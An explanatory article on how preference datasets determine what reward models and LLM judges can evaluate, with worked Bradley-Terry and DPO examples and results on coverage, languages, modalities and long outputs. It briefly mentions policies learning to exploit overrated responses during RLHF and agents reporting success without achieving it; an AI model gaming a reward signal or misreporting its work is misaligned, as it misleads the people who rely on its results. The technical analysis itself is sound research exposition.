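# How preference datasets shape what a judge model can evaluate

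## What a judge model is and how it learns from preferences

A judge model is an AI model that scores or compares other AI models' outputs, which are nearly always text. When a language model responds to a user's prompt, the judge rates that response or picks the better of two. Developers rely on judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because much of what people ask of a language model can't be checked by a program. A program can confirm that code passes its tests but not that a story is engaging, an example from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's account of a preference dataset that people labelled by hand.

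Most judges learn from datasets of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label that records which response was preferred. The label may come from a paid annotator, a website visitor or another AI model. What the judge can evaluate depends heavily on what these pairs contain.

The simplest use of a judge is evaluation. To find out whether a new model beats the old one, a developer has the judge compare the two models' answers to a few hundred prompts. A judge can also rank responses while a model is in use. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to one prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The most consequential use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the judge's scores to train a model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the judge scores it, and an algorithm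 adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another use, filtering training data.

An error does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In an evaluation, a wrong verdict misleads readers of the result. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N makes it easier to find a response that the judge overrates, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In RLHF, the policy can learn to produce such responses routinely. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from its starting point.

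### Kinds of judge

A reward model outputs a single score for each response. To build one, engineers usually take a trained language model (the base model) and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small "head". The base model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and the head computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

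A generative judge reads the prompt and the responses, then writes a verdict, often with some written reasoning first.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward for every response, which can be used to rank responses, so the policy can serve as a judge even though it wasn't built as one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, already treated DPO models as a separate category in 2024, alongside classifiers with a scalar head and generative models.

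### Training a reward model on one pair

Liu, Shi and Sun take their running example from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated the answers of 21 language models. One participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source (answer A). Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018 (answer B). The participant preferred answer A.

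Training begins with the reward model scoring both answers, r(A) and r(B). A formula then turns the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose A. Nearly all reward models use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Since the participant did choose A, the model should have given that outcome a high probability, and the loss measures how far it fell short:

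loss = −log P(A preferred to B) = log(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Real reward models use thousands of unnamed features, but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. The first is 1 if the answer names the right president and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the answer includes a caveat and 0 otherwise. Answer A has features (1, 1) and answer B has (0, 0). If the head starts with weights 0.3 and −0.8, naming the right president raises the score by 0.3 and a caveat lowers it by 0.8. Then r(A) = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and r(B) = 0, so the model wrongly scores B above A. The predicted probability for A is sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38, and the loss is 0.97.

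Gradient descent now moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, the move equals the step size, times (1 − P), times the difference between the two answers on that feature. With a step size of 0.5, both weights rise by 0.5 × 0.62 × 1 = 0.31, to 0.61 and −0.49. The new scores are r(A) = 0.12 and r(B) = 0, so A now ranks above B. The probability for A rises to 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63. The factor (1 − P) makes the step large when the model gives the preferred answer a low probability, and the step shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1. In practice, training also adjusts the base model's parameters with the same calculation, over many batches of pairs.

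The loss contains only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 10 points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 2.3 means nothing on its own. Liu, Shi and Sun show in statistical terms that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. The answers differed in both correctness and caution, and the two weights rose by exactly the same amount, because one label isn't enough to tell which of the two the participant cared about.

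### Implicit rewards and written verdicts

The implicit reward of a DPO model comes out of the same formula. Suppose a policy has reached the best possible trade-off between reward and the penalty for drift, where a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Mathematically, such a policy must give each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

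r(response) = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the original model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO puts what remains into the loss above and trains the policy directly. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53 per cent chance that a person prefers A. To use the policy as a judge, one divides each response's probability after training by its probability before training and picks the response with the higher ratio.

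Generative judges are trained differently from reward models because their output is text. Early ones had no special training; developers asked a capable language model which response was better. These judges were sensitive to style, length and the order of the responses, which is one reason developers began to train judges for the purpose. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do it. In imitation, a stronger "teacher" model writes reasoning and a verdict for each pair, the developer keeps the outputs whose verdict matches the label, and the judge learns to reproduce them. Preference optimisation also uses the teacher's mistakes. The judge learns, usually through DPO, to favour reasoning that reached the right verdict over reasoning that did not. Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher's explanations, since the judge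 writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict agrees with the label. In all three methods, the labels determine which verdicts are treated as right, so a generative judge depends on its dataset just as a reward model does.

### The three parts of a preference dataset

A preference dataset is the product of three separate choices: which prompts to include, which responses to set against each other, and who decides between them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, where they present a method for discovering which features a dataset's labels favour, write this as a factorisation:

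Pr(prompt, A, B, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(A, B | prompt) × Pr(label | A, B, prompt)

Someone samples a prompt, then a pair of responses conditional on the prompt, then a label conditional on the prompt and both responses.

HelpSteer3-Preference illustrates the decisions behind each factor. Wang and colleagues took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, sampled them by topic, complexity or language, and removed tasks with unsafe content. Two different models from a pool of 17 then responded to each prompt. Three to five annotators rated how much better one response was on a six-point scale, or declared neither valid. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed most and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. They could have changed any of these decisions without changing the other factors. PRISM and Community Alignment, a later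 dataset from Meta, come close to a controlled comparison. Annotators for both were told to start conversations about values, but PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment used one model, prompted to give a set of diverse answers.

The table lists seven widely used datasets. The figures for HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early dataset on helpful and harmless dialogue) and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe their dataset in *UltraFeedback*, and most of the PRISM figures come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Liu, Zeng and colleagues used SynPref-40M to build their Skywork reward models. The LMArena release covers votes on that public comparison site between April and July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports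 140,000 conversations, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the same data, lists 128,287 items.

| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Generators | Annotators | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 comparisons | Crowdworkers' own messages | A few early Anthropic models | 115 crowdworkers | English |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 340,025 pairs | 63,967 prompts from six public datasets | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | English |
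| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 comparisons; 68,371 scored responses | Participants' own, many about values and controversies | 21 models | 1,500 people across 75 countries | 99% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | WildChat-1M and ShareGPT | 17 models, two per prompt | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | English, with a 20% subset in 13 other languages |
| LMArena, 140k release (2025) | 128,287 votes | Voters' own | 53 models | Visitors to the site | Whatever voters write in |
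| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 comparisons | Partly preset, partly annotators' own | One model asked for diverse answers, plus a default Llama answer | 3,603 people in five countries | 66% non-English: French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | Over 40 public datasets | Many; over 99% of pairs contain model-written text | Language models and reward models, guided by human-checked labels | Over 95% English, about 2.5% Chinese |

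The dataset sizes are not directly comparable. In Community Alignment, an annotator picks one response out of four, which yields three preference pairs, whereas each entry in HelpSteer3-Preference is one pair that several people have read. A larger dataset is also not necessarily more varied. SynPref-40M is more than a hundred times as large as Community Alignment but has a far smaller share of non-English text. UltraFeedback has twice as many pairs as HH-RLHF but, in effect, only one annotator.

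### Accuracy, distribution shift and blind spots

Researchers usually measure a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it ranks the preferred response higher. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. Some benchmarks are harder because they set one good response against several bad ones. RewardBench 2 uses three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. It also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow", where a judge should rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. For generative judges, researchers often report consistent accuracy, which accounts for verdicts that change when the two responses are swapped.

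A judge model's average accuracy can hide large differences between domains. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the stronger open reward models of its time, averaged 75.3 per cent across the six domains of RewardBench 2. Its accuracy was 96.9 per cent on safety but only 37.5 per cent on precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u".

Test pairs may also differ from those the judge will be given in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is given later. Singh and colleagues distinguish two kinds for judges. The questions can change, for instance from school mathematics to law, and so can the responses, as when newer and stronger models replace the ones whose answers the judge trained on. The factorisation suggests a third kind, a shift in the labels, which occurs if the people whose preferences matter in use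 want something different from what the annotators wanted. RLHF itself causes a shift, because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data.

A blind spot here means a kind of input, or a feature of responses, on which a judge errs systematically because its training data did not settle how to judge it. Some other errors arise because annotators misread or misclick and the judge is trained on their labels. Those errors go in both directions, and more pairs from the same source tend to average them out, but more of the same data does not remove a blind spot. If every correct answer in the dataset carries a caveat and no wrong answer does, a million more pairs like the one about South Africa will still leave it open whether a bare correct answer should beat a wrong one with a caveat.

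People can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers prefer answer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, and no judge that gives everyone the same verdict can agree with more than 60 per cent of those readers. The gap would be the same if all 100 preferred A and 40 of them clicked the wrong button. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of who gave each label, which PRISM and Community Alignment keep and HH-RLHF does not. Using such records, Movva and colleagues showed that annotators in Community Alignment strongly favoured bulleted lists over paragraphs overall, while an estimated 18 per cent leaned the other way. A judge that learns to favour lists from this data will disappoint that minority, but the data covered the question and the judge learned the majority's answer. If a dataset has no labels from a group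 of people, however, the judge may err in a consistent direction about what that group prefers, and more labels from the original annotators will not correct it.

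## Why a preference dataset leaves some judgements undetermined

The single label on the South Africa pair could not show whether correctness or caution determined the preference, because the two responses differed in both. Adding more pairs will help only if the responses in some of them differ in just one of these features.

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w · f, where f lists a response's features and w their weights. The loss depends only on the reward gap within a pair, which equals w · d, where d is the difference between the two feature lists. Every training step therefore moves w along d. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, its entry in every d is zero and its weight never changes. If two features always differ together, their weights change together and the labels determine only the sum. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that reward learning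 is a logistic regression on feature differences, and that it can identify only those directions of w that affect the reward gap in some pair.

### Two judges with the same fit

Take 100 pairs in which one response is both more correct and longer than the other. With correctness listed first and length second, d = (1, 1) every time. Annotators prefer the more correct, longer response in 80 of the 100 pairs. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that share, so

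sigmoid(w_c + w_l) = 0.8, which gives w_c + w_l = ln 4 = 1.386

Any two weights with this sum fit the data equally well, and the starting point decides which ones training reaches. Starting from (0, 0), both weights rise by the same amount and end at (0.693, 0.693). If a judge starts from (0, 1), perhaps because its base model already favours long answers, training adds the remaining 0.386 in equal parts and the weights end at (0.193, 1.193). The two judges have the same loss, 0.50 per pair, and the same accuracy, so testing them on more pairs from the same source could not distinguish them.

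When both judges compare a correct answer with a longer wrong one, d = (1, −1). The first judge's reward gap is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, so its predicted probability that a person prefers the correct answer is 0.5. The second judge's gap is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. If people prefer the correct answer in 80 per cent of such cases, the second judge's choice matches theirs only 20 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

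Suppose the developer then collects 20 pairs with d = (1, −1), and annotators choose the correct answer in 16 of them. This adds a second condition, w_c − w_l = 1.386, and only the weights (1.386, 0) satisfy both. Length did not affect these annotators' choices, but the developer could not have learned this from the first 100 labels.

| Training data | Starting weights | Final weights (correctness, length) | Probability for a correct, longer answer | Probability for a correct, shorter answer |
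|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | (0, 0) | (0.693, 0.693) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 pairs | (0, 1) | (0.193, 1.193) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 120 pairs | Any | (1.386, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would favour an equal split between correctness and length from any starting point. It selects this split without any evidence about what annotators want, and the resulting judge still gives the same score to a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

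### Coverage of a new comparison

Real datasets rarely contain features that always differ together. More often two features differ together in most pairs and separately in a few, and it becomes a question of degree. Statisticians measure it with the information matrix:

H = the average over all training pairs of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability that one response beats the other, and d dᵀ is the grid of products of the entries of d. A pair adds most to H when the responses differ strongly and the outcome is hard to predict. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a foregone conclusion adds little. For a new comparison with feature difference d, the variance of the estimated reward gap after n training pairs is roughly

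variance = dᵀ H⁻¹ d / n

With the first 100 pairs of the worked example, every entry of H is 0.16, so H has no inverse and the uncertainty about d = (1, −1) is unlimited. With all 120 pairs, the variance is 0.0625 for d = (1, 1), where the correct answer is longer, and 0.3125 for d = (1, −1), where it is shorter. These variances give 95 per cent intervals of about 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.57 to 0.92 for the probability that people prefer the correct answer. Another million pairs with d = (1, 1) would shrink the first interval almost to a point but would not change the width of the second. Another 20 pairs with d = (1, −1) would halve the second variance.

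Coverage therefore depends on both the dataset and the new comparison. A dataset covers a comparison well if the variance is small for that comparison's d, and having many pairs does not ensure this. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee for linear rewards that has the same limit. The error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but their measure of error counts each direction only as much as the training pairs varied along it, so an error in a direction with no variation counts as zero, however large it is.

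Rare contrasts are a practical problem even when H has an inverse. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) give an example in which only one of L questions has an answer with a certain feature. If annotators receive questions at random, only one label in L carries information about that feature, and the bound on the judge's error grows with L. A developer can get a bound that doesn't depend on L by asking the informative question more often.

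Some quantities stay undetermined however varied the responses are. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because the loss never compares answers to different prompts. A developer who filters training data by keeping every response above a certain score therefore relies on differences between prompts that the labels did not determine. Score differences between responses to the same prompt can also be undetermined. If annotators compare answers 1 to 3 with each other, and 4 to 6 with each other, but never compare across the two groups, the gap between the groups' scores is arbitrary. Almost every response in RLHF is unique, so responses have to be linked through features they share. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons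 connect.

A preference dataset can leave more undetermined when the judge is more expressive. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Doubling all the means and standard deviations changes no predicted preference, so pairs alone can't identify either. The proposed remedy is to add, for each individual response, the probability that its quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

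### What carries over to neural networks

The algebra applies directly when engineers freeze the base model and train only the head. For a head with 4,096 weights, H has an inverse only if the dataset includes at least 4,096 pairs whose differences are linearly independent. Training usually adjusts the base model too, which changes the features.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) extend the analysis to smooth non-linear models trained with DPO. They replace d with the gradient of the reward gap, which measures how much the gap changes with a small change in each parameter. If all the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, these gradients are close to zero, and some directions remain unlearnable no matter how many labels annotators supply. They also give upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.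 Both bounds depend on the same information matrix, and the lower bound holds for any way of estimating the policy from those labels, so a better training algorithm can't make up for uninformative pairs.

Choosing response pairs by how likely a model is to produce them can waste labels. Han and colleagues ran simulations in which the initial policy strongly favoured a few responses. Sampling pairs in proportion to that policy's probabilities improved it little, even with more labels. Choosing pairs for their information gain produced much better policies from the same number of labels.

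Other parts of the linear picture do not carry over to neural networks. A feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair keeps its starting weight in a linear model, but features in a network share parameters, so a label about correctness can also change how the judge scores humour, even if no pair contained a joke. The loss may have many separate minima, and the information matrix describes only the neighbourhood of one of them. A network also has far more parameters than a typical dataset has pairs, so H never has an inverse in the full parameter space. Networks still generalise to new responses, so the base model and the training procedure must fill many of the gaps sensibly. Formulas based on H are therefore better for comparing two sets of pairs than for predicting the error of a large judge. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the accuracy of such local approximations has not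 been fully studied for deep reward models, and the proofs of Han and colleagues rely on coverage and regularity conditions that may hold only approximately for language models.

### Judges that agree in testing and disagree in use

If preference data leaves part of a judge undetermined, judges trained on the same pairs should agree on test pairs from the same source and diverge on pairs from other sources. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested for it in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

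The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points for Reddit summaries and for helpful dialogue. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen response markedly lower than the model that had chosen it, and this gap did not disappear in the larger models. Agreement fell further during RLHF, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original policy was weak.

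Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more than those without, so the base model determined some of the judgements that the preference data left open. Averaging the scores of several reward models only partly helped, because the models sometimes made the same error.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result from a setup in which less could vary. The researchers froze Google's Gemma-2B-IT model and trained ten heads on it with the same preference data, so only 2,048 weights per head could differ. Their scores still differed by more than a constant offset. This is close to the worked example, where the features are fixed and the final weights differ, though some of the difference may come from stopping training before the weights had settled.

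Judge models may also reach the same verdicts in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which studied machine-learning models in general, used four methods to estimate which parts of an input influenced a prediction. It found that models that performed about equally well could rely on different features. The number of such models was not directly related to how much they disagreed on individual predictions.

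### Overlap as a causal condition

Whether a bare correct answer should beat a wrong one with a caveat is a question about an intervention, namely what people would choose if someone removed the caveat and changed nothing else. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies causal inference to this question, treating the prompt and responses as a treatment and the label as its outcome. The labels then support conclusions about new pairs under two main conditions. Who judges a pair must be unrelated to its content, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing (positivity, or overlap).

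No dataset can contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap only in the features that influence preferences. The first 100 pairs of the worked example fail even this weaker requirement. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 120 pairs never included two answers that differed only in correctness, but they still determined both weights because the reward was a simple sum. When features interact, a judge needs data on more combinations of them. For instance, people may want more concise answers in summaries than in creative writing, so pairs from one task can't show the best length for the other.

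To measure how much weak overlap harms reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the true reward to one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained reward models on subsets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. For the out-of-distribution test, they used responses whose two scores were negatively correlated.

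| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Even the reward model trained without any correlation lost almost five points on the second test, so part of each gap has another cause. The correlation accounts for the further fall from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent, but it barely changes scores on the usual test. Because overlap was weak here but never absent, the reward models could have recovered with enough data. The information matrix shows roughly how much they would need. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two equally variable features has a tenth of the variance it has at zero, so a developer needs about ten times as many pairs to estimate it equally well. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation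 is 0.63.

The other condition fails when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like technical detail, so a judge may learn that everyone who asks such questions wants jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme case with HH-RLHF, where annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Using a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective, they trained judges that received the objective as an input. When each prompt type had only one objective in training, as in the original data, all three judge designs scored just under 55 per cent on the missing combinations. Accuracy rose as the training data included more examples of those combinations.

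### When a good fit still produces a bad policy

When a policy learns from a flawed judge, researchers measure the damage as regret, the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. In the worked example, regret depends on what the policy can write. If it can write answers that are both correct and long, all the judges in the table rank those first and regret is zero. On a harder question, where it can write only a short correct answer or a long wrong one, the judge with weights (0.193, 1.193) gives the wrong answer the higher score.

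Zhu and colleagues proved that more data does not always fix this. In their example with four possible responses, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring one has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the judge has learned from. A response that annotators have compared only once may score high because of chance in that one label, and further comparisons among the other responses won't correct the score. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated weights converged in the directions the data covered, but the policy still performed poorly.

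A pessimistic policy, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, does better on the same problem, and its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general guarantee requires the pairs to cover the responses a good policy would produce, which is a much weaker condition than covering every response. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for drift as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses the data covers.

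A judge's accuracy also does not determine how well a policy will learn from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the judge gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy currently writes, and that a more accurate judge can have this defect while a less accurate one does not. The judge with weights (0.693, 0.693) is an extreme case. It gives a short correct answer and a long wrong one the same score, 0.693, so a policy that writes only those two kinds of answer gets no training signal.

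Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on training. An error may do little harm if it leaves a response scoring below the policy's initial average, or if the policy is very unlikely to write that response. Underrating a mediocre response that the policy writes often can even help, because it can stop training from stalling there. Their proofs cover a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, and the protection against errors on unlikely responses weakens quickly as training goes on. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, accuracy measures that weight errors by likely harm usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

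Even unlimited data with good coverage is not enough to recover the reward if the labels measure something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses tasks with several steps, where annotators may prefer a step because of what it usually leads to. The learned reward then fits the labels perfectly but equals the long-run value of each situation, up to a constant. In the paper's example, a policy trained on this learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, although a positive average is possible, because it keeps collecting learned reward in promising situations and never moves on to the payoff.

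## Gaps that come from the prompts: tasks, languages and dialects

The prompts in a preference dataset limit what a reward model can learn from the labels. If every prompt asks for a short answer in English, annotators never compare the metre of two Hindi poems or how well the sections of two 30-page reports fit together. The reward model will still score such poems and reports, but the scores will depend on what the base model learned before preference training and on what carries over from other prompts.

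A judge may fail on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, such as one in Hindi, because the preference data lacks the right contrasts or because the base model handles Hindi poorly. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to train the same base model on different sets of prompts and compare the resulting judges. Most published tests instead compare finished judges that differ in base model, data and training method, so the cause of a failure is hard to identify.

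### Text, images, video and audio

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Reward*, came close to the controlled comparison. They trained a reward model several times from MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images and audio, using different kinds of preference pairs each time. Their test has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, labelled by three doctoral students in computer science. The responses are text in four tasks and images, videos, sounds or 3D objects in the other five. Each pair comes with a written criterion. The two responses may tie, so guessing among the three outcomes scores about 33 per cent.

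| What the judge had to compare | Trained on text pairs | Trained on generated images and videos | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.3% | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Text answers about an image | 54.7% | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| Text answers about a video | 66.4% | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| Text answers about a sound clip | 69.8% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Generated images | 45.4% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| Generated videos | 43.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
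| Generated sound | 56.0% | 56.9% | 64.0% |
| Generated 3D objects | 49.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Edited images | 54.2% | 60.3% | 59.0% |

All three judges started from the same base model, so the differences in their scores come from the training data. The judge trained on text scored 21 points lower than the one trained on images and videos when evaluating generated videos, and 22 points higher when evaluating text answers. The base model could learn either skill, but training on only one of these sets of preference pairs did not produce both.

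Some skills did carry over. The judge trained on text came within three points of the fully trained one on answers about videos and sound clips, although its preference data contained neither. Training on images and videos helped with 3D objects, which the judges saw as pictures taken from several angles. Carry-over seems to depend more on the kind of response being compared than on the content of the prompt. But the sets of pairs also differed in size and source, so the medium may not explain every gap.

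General-purpose models are uneven in the same way without any of this training. GPT-4o scored 78.2 per cent on text answers and 59.3 per cent on generated images, and its audio version scored 44.5 per cent on generated sound. It is unclear from these scores whether the cause is OpenAI's preference data or the model's ability to process audio. A capable base model can also make up for missing preference pairs. On the seven tasks without audio, Google's Gemma-3-27B, given only a prompt, averaged 65.1 per cent, while the fully trained judge averaged 64.8 per cent. The scoring favoured the trained judge, because Jin and colleagues set that judge's threshold for declaring a tie at the value that gave the highest accuracy.

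### Long outputs and records of actions

Most tests of judges use short responses. Those in RewardBench 2 average 312 tokens (words or parts of words). In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, whose responses average about 9,250 tokens. Its 1,944 items include research reports, surveys of scientific literature, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning, all with reference judgements from experts. The team tested eight judges with no help, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with reference material did best, agreeing with the experts 67.4 per cent of the time. The mean over all 32 combinations of judge and setting was 56.4 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing on pairs without ties.

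Length alone does not explain these results. When Chen and colleagues sorted the items in each of their six source datasets by length, accuracy generally fell as responses grew longer in three datasets but showed no steady decline in the other three. Reference material made a much larger difference on one task, deciding whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the right answer. It raised the judges' average accuracy from 55 to 82 per cent while the reasoning stayed the same length, so their main difficulty had been not knowing the answer rather than getting through the text.

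Rubrics raised accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent on one set of research reports but lowered it on the medical reviews. One failure suggests why long reports are difficult to judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on general software syntax, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

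All of these judges were prompted general-purpose models. Nobody compared versions of the same base model trained on short pairs and on long pairs, so the results do not show that missing preference data caused the errors. The judges did better with reference material, which suggests that the errors were at least partly due to missing knowledge.

The record of an AI agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and their results, can be just as long. LongJudgeBench contains no such records, so its figures may not apply to them. To judge one, a model has to work out whether the agent reached its goal, which can depend on one step among hundreds. Pairs of single chat answers never contrast a run in which the agent succeeded with one in which it only reported success. A judge trained only on chat therefore has to rely on its base model's ability to distinguish the two.

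### Languages

English dominates most of the large preference datasets, and researchers have measured the effect on other languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 other languages with Google Translate. Human reviewers then removed items with several translation errors or concepts specific to English, which left about 2,870 pairs per language on chat, safety and reasoning. The benchmark also includes a smaller test on rating translations.

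Every judge did worse in other languages than in English. Generative judges lost 3 points on average and at most 6, while reward models and DPO models lost more than 8 on average and up to 13. Among the ten best judges, the average loss was 6.2 points on ordinary chat but only 2.3 on reasoning, where there is usually a right answer in any language. Average accuracy across all judges ranged from 68.7 per cent in Portuguese to 62.8 per cent in Arabic, and it tended to be higher in languages with more training text available.

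This comparison does not show that writing out a verdict makes a judge more multilingual, because the generative judges included GPT-4 and models with 70 billion parameters or more, while the two reward models in the top ten had 7 and 8 billion. Some of the loss also came from the test's translations, since accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google's translations than with those of a weaker system.

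*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge trained on English preferences in other languages. The judge was the implicit reward of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, which is in English. It agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 71 per cent of pairs in English but on only 54 to 57 per cent in Spanish, Russian, German and French. When the team gave the judge the prompt in English and left the responses unchanged, agreement rose to between 61 and 69 per cent. So the judge could evaluate French responses, for example, more accurately than it did when the prompt was also in French. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the team had selected the pairs using the scores from English prompts, and 100 pairs per language leave a margin of about ten points either way. Translating the responses into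 English as well lowered agreement to 46 to 48 per cent, no better than chance, perhaps because translation distorted them.

Developers have since trained judges on many languages at once. For their mR3 judges, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, collected 100,000 examples in 72 languages, with reasoning written by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept an example only if that teacher reached the right verdict both when it reasoned in English and when it reasoned in the language of the input. They also dropped examples that a smaller model got right every time. Their results include three versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B:

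| Judge | English (RewardBench) | 23 languages (M-RewardBench) | 18 languages (MM-Eval) | Indonesian (IndoPref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| Trained on English only (R3) | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| Trained on 72 languages (mR3) | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |

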